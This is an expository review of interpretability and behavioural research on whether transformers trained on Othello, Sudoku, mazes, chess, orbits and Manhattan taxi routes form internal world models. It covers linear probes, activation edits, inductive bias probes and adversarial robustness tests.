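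Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, while linear probes for black and white peaked at 75 percent. A linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour just from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × p = 1, but no weighted sum of m and p, even with a constant added, has the same sign as their product in all four cases. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 47 percent of the board averaged over a whole game. If it found all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 73 percent of the time, close to the observed 75 percent.

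Part of any such score is easy to achieve, because a disc that nobody has flipped still belongs to whoever played it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, therefore compares the Othello probes with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. Anything a probe gets right beyond that baseline must come from information about flips. By this measure, too, the case for a world model is strongest when the probe classifies discs as "mine" or "yours".

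The simpler encoding also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. This left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the older method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per case.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This does not fit a simple sequence in which the network works out the board and then the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are close to being legal moves, so a cue such as "empty and surrounded by the opponent's discs" might be enough to identify them. Edits to the network's internal board after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors compared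 with 1.99 without an edit. They infer that the network probably has several circuits for the same task.

### How narrow rules compute the board

A transformer cannot follow a whole game the way a person would from a list of moves, by updating a board after each one. If it completes the board for move 20 at layer 5, the computation for move 21 can only read that board from layer 6 onward. Each update would take a layer, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a 60-move game would need about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must work out most of the board in parallel.

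A 2024 analysis concluded that OthelloGPT probably tracks the board with a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which extends that work, describes an example from the 2024 analysis, a single MLP unit in an early layer. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. This is correct when the new disc on A4 and an older one on D4 trap the opponent's discs on B4 and C4. The unit applies this rule only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

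The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom, so its errors are predictable. Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 is already black and C4 is white. Nothing on this line flips, because there is no white disc next to A4, but the unit still pushes C4 towards black, and other rules have to outweigh it. The 2024 analysis found that the network took more layers to settle on the right colours when this unit fired by mistake, and that its estimates for squares often rose and fell from layer to layer. Both findings fit a network that sums many partly reliable rules. The rules explain some temporary errors inside the network. The same analysis suggested that they might also explain its rare illegal moves, but did not test this, and it could not rule out a more compact algorithm operating alongside them.

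Other units, mostly in later layers, respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. To find them automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each MLP unit. The tree predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether C3 is empty. In layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7), the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still chose legal moves when the researchers replaced these rule-like units with their trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units altogether.

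They also removed only the units associated with one pattern, for instance a diagonal that makes H3 legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8 percent where a different pattern did. Both figures are averages over the 48 squares outside the middle of the board. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the probability did not fall that far, so the network has other ways to find the move. More than half the units in layer 5 do not fit a short tree. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not consist of such rules.

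### A represented board and a bag of rules

The terms "world model" and "bag of heuristics" describe different parts of the same network. Othello-GPT has activations that match the board, and changing them changes its moves as the rules of Othello require, so it has a world model in the sense used here. That definition does not specify how the network works out the board or turns it into a list of moves. The network seems to do much of both with narrow rules, just as 179 crude detectors could together compare the latitudes of two cities.

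This also explains how the network could succeed on boards that no game can reach. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs that run outwards from its square. In the example above, B5 became legal because it was empty, C5 held a black disc and D5 held a white one. That line occurs in many ordinary games, and only its combination with the rest of the board is new. A separate detector for each line pattern would therefore handle the edited board as well as a general procedure would.

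The impossible-board test therefore shows that Othello-GPT generalises to new combinations of familiar lines, which rules out the possibility that it has only memorised which moves follow which openings. The test does not show that the network could handle an unfamiliar line. Nor does it measure how well the early layers build a board from unusual moves, because the edit bypasses those layers. A better test would remove from the training data every game with, say, a capture of four discs along the top edge. A network that had learned a single flipping procedure could still handle that capture, but one that had learned a collection of local rules might have no rule for it.

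Othello-GPT's input does not mark when a player passes, and the network makes more errors after a pass. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that it predicts a legal move in 99.94 percent of positions overall but in 98.67 percent after a pass. Several of its attention heads alternate between odd and even moves, which works well for telling the players apart until somebody passes. If the network relied on this cue alone, it would reverse the ownership of every disc after a pass and get many more moves wrong. It must therefore have some way to correct for passes, though a less reliable one.

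Errors are also more likely late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rates above, which count only the top prediction. The late increase comes in the phase where the probes recover the board less accurately and the moves often appear before the board, but nobody has shown that one causes the other.

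Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training a classifier on labelled examples. Their detector measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compares the shifts just before and just after the move being tested. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of a large set, raised this to about 75 percent. The detector gives some warning of illegal moves, but does not identify which part of the network's computation went wrong.

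### The same board under different rules

If Othello-GPT's internal board were tied closely to one game's moves, a network trained on two games might need two separate boards. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training networks of the same size on pairs of Othello-like games. One variant flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. Another deletes trapped discs and allows a move next to any disc of the player's own colour. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

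Chawla and colleagues fitted a probe on ordinary Othello and used its directions to edit the network's internal board state in variants with changed rules. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with a probe fitted on the variant itself. The network had evidently used mostly the same board representation for both games.

The scrambled game gave a clearer test of whether the network's representation of the board depends on particular tokens. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after the researchers rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Fitting a rotation raised the cosine to 0.68 even for random directions, so they also checked the match on new games. They ran ordinary games through the network, applied one fixed rotation to the activations, and scored the output against the legal moves in the scrambled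 version. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is equal probability for every square, the score was close to 1 with the rotation applied at almost any layer and −2.9 without it.

These networks had trained on both games in each pair, so the results concern how a network shares structure between familiar games. They do not show that it could use its internal representation of the board under new rules.

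Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) gave the same task to seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games is much less robust than the version trained on random moves when an adversary substitutes other legal moves.

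### Sudoku by row, column and box

Othello-GPT represents the board square by square, as a person would describe it. Sudoku suggests a different arrangement. The player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. The rules therefore apply to 27 overlapping groups of cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, asked whether a network would organise its activations by cell or by group.

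They trained an eight-layer transformer on the step-by-step solutions of 2.7 million puzzles. Each solution listed the given digits, then the digits that a solver program filled in, including guesses that it later took back. On 150,000 held-out puzzles, the network completed 97.5 percent of grids correctly. The researchers then fitted three sets of linear probes to the activations at the end of the clues:

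| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 80 percent |
| Whether a digit is still possible in a cell | 729 | 100 percent |
| Whether a digit already appears in a row, column or box | 243 | 100 percent |

The last two results are connected. Let a(S, d) be 1 if digit d already appears in group S and 0 otherwise. Then d is still possible in an empty cell exactly when

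a(row, d) + a(column, d) + a(box, d) = 0

A network that stores the 243 values of a(S, d) therefore provides the possible digits for every cell as a weighted sum. If it stores these values along directions of equal length at right angles to each other, the probes for the same digit in two different cells should have a cosine of 1/3 when the cells share one group, 2/3 when they share two and 0 when they share none. The measured averages were about 0.33, 0.65 and nearly 0.

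This supports Kniazev and Fijalkow's conclusion that the network organises the puzzle by row, column and box. The activations also contain information about which digits each cell could still take, apparently assembled from its row, column and box, but only imprecise information about which digit is already there.

The values a(S, d) are easy to compute. No digit can repeat within a group, so a(S, d) is the number of clues that put d in S. Such a simple function of the input would hardly count as learned under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. But the digit in each cell is at least as easy to read from the clues, and the network did not store it as cleanly, so the interesting result is which information it stored cleanly. Limited space may have contributed, since the residual stream has 576 dimensions, which is more than the 243 combinations of group and digit but fewer than the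 729 combinations of cell and digit.

### From possible digits to a move

To check that the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles in which it was about to put digit d in a certain cell. They recorded its activations before this step (x₁) and after it (x₂), then changed the earlier activations to

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ · x₂ − ŵ · x₁) ŵ

where the sum runs over three probe directions ŵ, for d in the cell's row, column and box. This edit tells later layers that d is already present in all three groups. The score for the planned move fell by up to 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the network's top choice changed in about 99 percent of cases. At the layers where the edit was strongest, the new choice was a valid move on the original board roughly three times out of four. The edit therefore left most of the puzzle intact but also did some damage. Kniazev and Fijalkow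 acknowledge that this evidence rests on a single method of patching.

Attention heads in the middle layers help apply the rules. Many of them attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to three neighbouring ones. They lower the scores of digits that already appear there and raise the scores of digits that don't. The researchers tested three of these heads by removing each one's contribution separately. The scores of illegal moves in that head's area rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while those in a comparable area fell slightly.

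The last MLP layer then handles the simplest kind of move, a cell with only one possible digit left. It contains 91 units that are each active when one particular cell reaches this state. They cover all 81 cells, with one unit each for 71 cells and two each for the other ten. Each unit raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. Earlier layers have already put the correct digit first in 98.8 percent of cases, so it stays first. The researchers tested 1,000 positions in which the cell the network was about to fill and another cell each had only one possible digit. When they removed the units for the first cell, the correct move lost 0.59 of its probability on average, and the score for the other cell rose slightly.

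Each of these units covers one place on the board, like the rule for A4 in Othello-GPT. But here the set is complete and each unit's condition is close to the exact rule, so the 91 units amount to a general procedure for a 9-by-9 grid. They do not explain how the network finds harder moves or decides what to guess.

The 150,000 test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, so the high score is an in-distribution result and doesn't show whether the mechanism would still work on, for example, puzzles with far fewer clues than usual. Kniazev and Fijalkow came closest to testing changed conditions when they fitted their probes at the end of the clues and applied them unchanged as the grid filled up. The probes' exact accuracy fell towards zero, but in the middle layers they still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. The information was still there, and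 only the threshold between "present" and "absent" had become wrong. Accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the representation had broken down.

### Chess and mazes

The same methods have found board states in models of chess. In 2024, Adam Karvonen used linear probes and differences between average activations to study a language model trained on chess games. He found structured representations of the game, according to *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela receives the board as its input, so finding the current position inside it would mean little. They found that Leela also represents good future moves, and that in certain positions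 its choice of move depends on these representations. Leela is not a language model, and its training rewards strong play, whereas Othello-GPT only had to continue games.

Spies and colleagues linked an internal state to a specific failure on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers to write out the path between two cells of a maze. The prompt lists every pair of connected neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair. The two main models, Stan and Terry, had almost the same size and structure and differed mainly in how they encoded a token's position in the prompt. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry used rotary embeddings, which represent positions by rotating vectors. Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry 94.3 percent.

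In both models, attention heads in the first layer gathered information about each pair of cells at the semicolon that follows it. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual connections. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one that it used at every semicolon. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single probe direction had failed, even though probes could decode the maze.

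The researchers switched connection features on or off and checked whether the model's path fitted the altered maze. Switching a connection on generally worked better than switching one off. In Stan, adding connections worked in 35 percent of cases and removing them never worked. The removal prompts had to list one more connection than Stan could handle, so Stan failed before any edit was made.

Stan could therefore sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers inserted it into the activations, but not when the prompt contained the longer list of connections. Its difficulty was at least partly in reading a longer prompt, and much less in using the extra connection. Of all the models they trained, only those with rotary embeddings could solve any mazes with more connections than the training mazes. Probing or editing the models on mazes of ordinary size would have found a working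 map in both Stan and Terry, but would not have shown which could handle a longer list.

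## Judging a model's world knowledge from its behaviour alone

Probes and interventions need access to a network's activations, and the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, but the most common one, which counts legal moves, cannot distinguish a compact model of a game from a large set of narrow rules like those in Othello-GPT. Several groups have therefore looked for behaviour that would differ between the two.

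### Learning a new task from a hundred examples

A physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out the force on a planet from a few measurements, because the laws leave few possibilities open. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. The researchers train a network further on small new tasks and check whether its answers on other inputs fit a proposed world model. They call this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. Although the test is called a probe, it does not read the network's activations.

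In the simplest setting, an object moves left, right or stays put on a short line of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads. The network receives only the list of moves. If the frog starts on pad 1, the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to pad 2.

The researchers randomly label each pad 0 or 1, then fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the pad where it ends. A network that uses the frog's position should afterwards give the same label to any two lists that end on the same pad, while one that relies on the last move will not. They repeat this with 100 random datasets, starting from the original network each time.

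In general, a proposed world model assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. Let m(x) be the network's answer for x after fine-tuning on one of the datasets. The two measures, averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs, are

R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB is high when the network gives similar outputs for inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high when it gives different outputs for inputs in different states. Both measures are needed because a network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, while one that labels inputs erratically can have a high D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For numerical answers, they compare the network with an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state.

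### Orbits without Newton's law

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. For predictions 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

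They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which follows the law F = G m₁m₂/r². With 1 percent of the true force vectors from our own solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one sun and one planet. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including these three:

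- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

An oracle that averaged the two most similar known states led to the correct law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used task-specific heuristics and applied a different law to each sample.

The evidence that the fine-tuned network lacks Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it has several other laws. All five formulas describe this one network's predictions, and if those predictions follow no short formula, the search will find a different poor fit in each sample. The first and third formulas above each depend on a single mass, m₁ in one and m₂ in the other. One of these must be the planet's mass, which is at most 0.001 in the simulation's units, so at least one of the two formulas gives practically the same force everywhere.

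Another problem with asking for the force in these systems is that the network cannot infer a planet's mass from the positions, because the mass hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motions, and recovered F ∝ m₁/exp(r). This force weakens with distance, as Newton's does, but it follows a different law. Missing information about mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

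In a small test, researchers gave each of three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor.

### Boards that allow the same moves

The experiments on lily pads and Othello included transformers and networks of other designs, such as LSTMs, which carry a running memory from one move to the next, and Mamba, a more recent design that also does so. After training on moves, every network always chose a legal move on five pads, and at least 99.2 percent of their choices in Othello were legal. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower:

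| Network | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, trained on moves | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The networks did well with only two pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads increased. Training the transformer on Othello moves left its R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

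Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states with the same legal moves. On five pads, the frog can move either way from any of the middle three, so those three have the same legal moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of pads with the same legal moves and 0.71 for other pairs. In Othello, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, many boards contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves.

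A simpler explanation for the gap on the pads could be that the network confuses neighbouring pads. Two different pads with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while other pairs are 2.3 steps apart, so this confusion would also give the first group a lower D-IB.

The Othello scores are consistent with the experiments in which edits to the internal board changed the network's moves as the rules require. Those edits tested whether the network uses the board to choose moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it also uses the board for a new task. That task is unusual in giving each complete board its own random label. A network that stores the board square by square could easily give the same label to two boards that differ by a few discs, which would lower its D-IB even if it had every disc right.

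On more natural tasks, training on moves helped a great deal. The transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs on the board 95.6 percent of the time with this training and 75.4 percent without it. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores did better on three such tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without saying whether these are positive or negative. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks (five designs, each with and without training on moves) gives the same values, but negative. Networks with a higher ratio therefore tended to do worse. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8. These results come from only ten networks, but they don't support using the combined score to predict performance on new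 tasks.

### Training that changes the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector. These vectors started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from them with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

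Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up over a long prediction. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which depends on the sun's mass and the planet's distance from it. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. In a network limited to two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with about 0.9. In a network with 100 positions, the ellipse scored 0.998 and the force about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained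 them.

The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations very different from its training data.

Their setting was simpler than the original. The sun's mass was the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which may find the force in the network's activations even if the network never used it to predict the next position. The equation above can be rearranged to give acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions, so activations that contain an accurate prediction of the next position may also contain the force.

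The training task matters as well. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one to another. Each world obeys a rule, such as "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained networks on 95 percent of the transitions and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training transitions and the rule.

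When the input showed the intermediate state of each two-step path, the networks learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on new ones, except under a trivial rule that made two actions identical. Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate state, so the network had to work out the combined effect of both actions. With the same paths, average accuracy on new transitions rose to 96 percent for three rules: one action undoes another, two actions give the same result in either order, or one action equals two others in succession. The gain appeared in transformers and in networks of other designs. Neither showing nor hiding the intermediate state worked for rules under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

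Accuracy also depended on how much reasoning a new transition required. Transformers trained on two-step paths were right in 95 percent of cases that followed directly from the training data, but in 49 percent of cases that required inferring another missing transition first. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy in the cases requiring the extra inference to 95 percent.

Hiding the intermediate step had a similar effect on pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned them on family relations and then asked about grandparents. Accuracy was about 1 percent after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but 73 percent after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The second wording nearly states the answer, since the model only has to learn that "parent's parent" means "grandparent".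 When the researchers removed this kind of shortcut from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 percent, still far above chance.

### Steering a chess model into an illegal move

A network can choose legal moves in nearly every ordinary chess game and still have gaps in its knowledge of the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such gaps. They call a network sound if its next move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves that a network is not sound.

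Researchers trained 24 transformers of the same size on six collections of games, using four training methods. An adversary then played White against each network. The strongest version of the adversary chose the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Each network played 1,000 games from openings in its own training data, and the adversary won a game if the network made an illegal move.

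The table gives results for ordinary next-token training, with each token of the network's moves drawn from the four it considered most probable.

| Training games | Failures against random legal moves | Failures against the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96% | over 99% |
| 2 million random | 89% | over 99% |
| 10 million random | 70% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95% | over 99% |
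| 8 million played by chess engines | 33% | 79% |
| 16 million played by people online | 25% | 65% |

These rates are per game. In ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose a legal move at least 99.75 percent of the time. At 99.75 percent, if errors were independent, a network making 70 moves would make at least one illegal move in about 16 percent of games. The failure rate under attack was well above this, but it fell with more training data.

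The best network did well partly because the positions were familiar. When it always played its most probable move, the strongest attack succeeded in just under 39 percent of games. After 20, 40 and 60 random legal moves, the success rate rose to 67, 79 and 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on sensible games mostly plays sensible moves, which keep the game close to its training data, whereas a random opening does not.

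Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board, since the rules of chess don't depend on how long a game has lasted. But the networks follow the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position in the text. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond move 150, so the networks may have had the same difficulty with long inputs as the maze model Stan.

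Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to decode the board. An adversary that chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible was often worse at causing illegal moves than one that played at random. When it did cause one, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the networks. But they probed only the last layer. Earlier layers might already have used the board to work out the legal moves, so this doesn't conflict with the Othello interventions, which changed the board representation earlier in the network.

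### One belief behind many answers

Outside board games, researchers often have no complete set of rules to compare a model with, but they can still check whether its answers are consistent with each other. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to many questions about the same case.

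The study used 500 cases from each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produces the higher result. Nine language models answered 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision. A decision prompt might, for example, set a probability threshold of 20 percent, say that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins four points or loses one. In all three, the model should act if it thinks the probability is above 20 percent. A model that puts the probability at 25 percent should act each time, but should decline if the threshold rises to 33 percent.

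To predict decisions in an unfamiliar wording or domain, Smolin and Wilder used

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), z is the inferred belief and τ is the threshold. The value of z is specific to each case, while α and β are shared across wordings and domains. If β is large, the model switches abruptly from declining to acting as z passes the threshold.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and two wordings and tested it on the third of each, though the researchers still inferred the belief from the model's other answers about the case. Asking the best models for a probability achieved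 more than 90 percent of the same predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent, and they often required a higher probability to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

This is good evidence that capable models' decisions can be predicted in new wordings and domains without looking inside them. It does not show how a model arrives at its belief, a question that Smolin and Wilder leave open. A model could use a weighted sum of heuristics to compute a single score for a patient, then answer all 16 prompts from that score. The belief could also be consistently wrong, since the test compares a model's answers with one another and not with the facts.

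The model's belief is also not always fixed before it starts to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them.

### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers also test frontier models on tasks designed to be new to them, such as games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. If the tasks really are new to the model, a high score shows that it did more than recall memorised answers, but not whether it worked out the rules of each game or combined patterns of play learned from similar games.

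Liu and colleagues' Newtonian and Keplerian networks could both predict orbits that were not in their training data, even though their activations emphasised different quantities. In a game, an experimenter could test how a model represents the rules by changing one partway through. A model that relies on habits should keep making the moves that the old rule rewarded, while one that represents the rules separately should need to revise only the changed rule.

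## The Manhattan taxi model, tested from outside and from inside

Researchers have run demanding behavioural tests on networks that write directions through Manhattan, and have then traced the failures to specific events in the activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three of these networks for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and concluded from the networks' behaviour that none had recovered the street map. A later analysis of the best of the three found a nearly complete map inside it.

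### Learning a city from directions

The map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each a one-way link. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, and the moves between them as compass directions such as N or SW, followed by an end marker. Intersections are arbitrary tokens, so the network receives no coordinates or list of streets.

Vafa and colleagues built three collections of routes. The first contains the shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in 2014 (2.9 million routes). The second contains shortest paths computed after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic (31 million). The third contains random walks, which take a random direction at each intersection, with the endpoint treated as the destination (91 million). The network trained on the first collection has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, while the other two networks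 each have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

All three networks did very well on the usual measures. For origin-destination pairs absent from training, they produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the shortest-path network's routes were the true shortest path. Nearly every next move they predicted was legal. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases.

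Legal next moves are weak evidence, however, because very different positions can allow the same moves. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column fills up only after 1,000 discs.

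### Two routes to the same corner

To look further ahead than one move, the researchers relied on a simple fact about maps. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, anything that can legally follow one route can also follow the other. Their compression test samples two such routes, s₁ and s₂, and has the network write 30 continuations of s₁ up to the end marker. It then checks every token x_j of every continuation after the other route:

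m(x_j | s₂ x₁ … x_{j−1}) > ε

Here m is the probability that the network gives the token, and ε is 0.01. A single token below the threshold makes the pair fail. A companion test, called distinction, takes routes to two different states and finds the continuations that are legal from only one of them. It then measures how many of those continuations the network also treats as legal from only that state.

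The detour test sometimes replaces the network's chosen move with its lowest-ranked legal move, as if the driver had ignored the directions. The destination can always still be reached.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
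| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 partly reflects how strict the test is. If a continuation has 50 moves, the network must clear the threshold 1,500 times. If it had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of failing each time, a pair would pass only 47 percent of the time. The score also depends on the threshold, ε. At one in ten thousand, this network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted almost anything.

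A network can still pass the test in its current form. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the less robust version trained on championship games scored 0.00.

The best-known result is a map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm laid the routes over Manhattan, following real streets for as long as each route was legal. When a move was illegal, the algorithm added a street, placed where the most later moves would make sense. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to pass over others.

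As a control, the researchers mislabelled random moves in correct routes, altering as many routes as the network had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just isolated mislabelled moves. The control does not rule out that the network has the right map but loses its place on it and continues from the wrong corner.

The detour results are ambiguous in the same way. A network trained on shortest paths has never been trained on a route with a wrong turn, so one detour makes the whole list of moves unfamiliar. The collapse in its performance could come from an inaccurate internal map or from a failure to work out where an unfamiliar route has led.

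### The intersections inside the network

*World Modeling in Transformers*, a preprint from September 2026 by Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas, examines the activations of the random-walk network. The researchers ran training rides through it and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each intersection v. Subtracting the average over all intersections gives a direction for that intersection:

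u_v = c_v − c̄

where c_v is the average for v and c̄ the overall average. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the nearest c_v. At layer 18, this was right for 99.7 percent of positions. By intersection, 99.6 percent of them were decoded with an accuracy of at least 90 percent.

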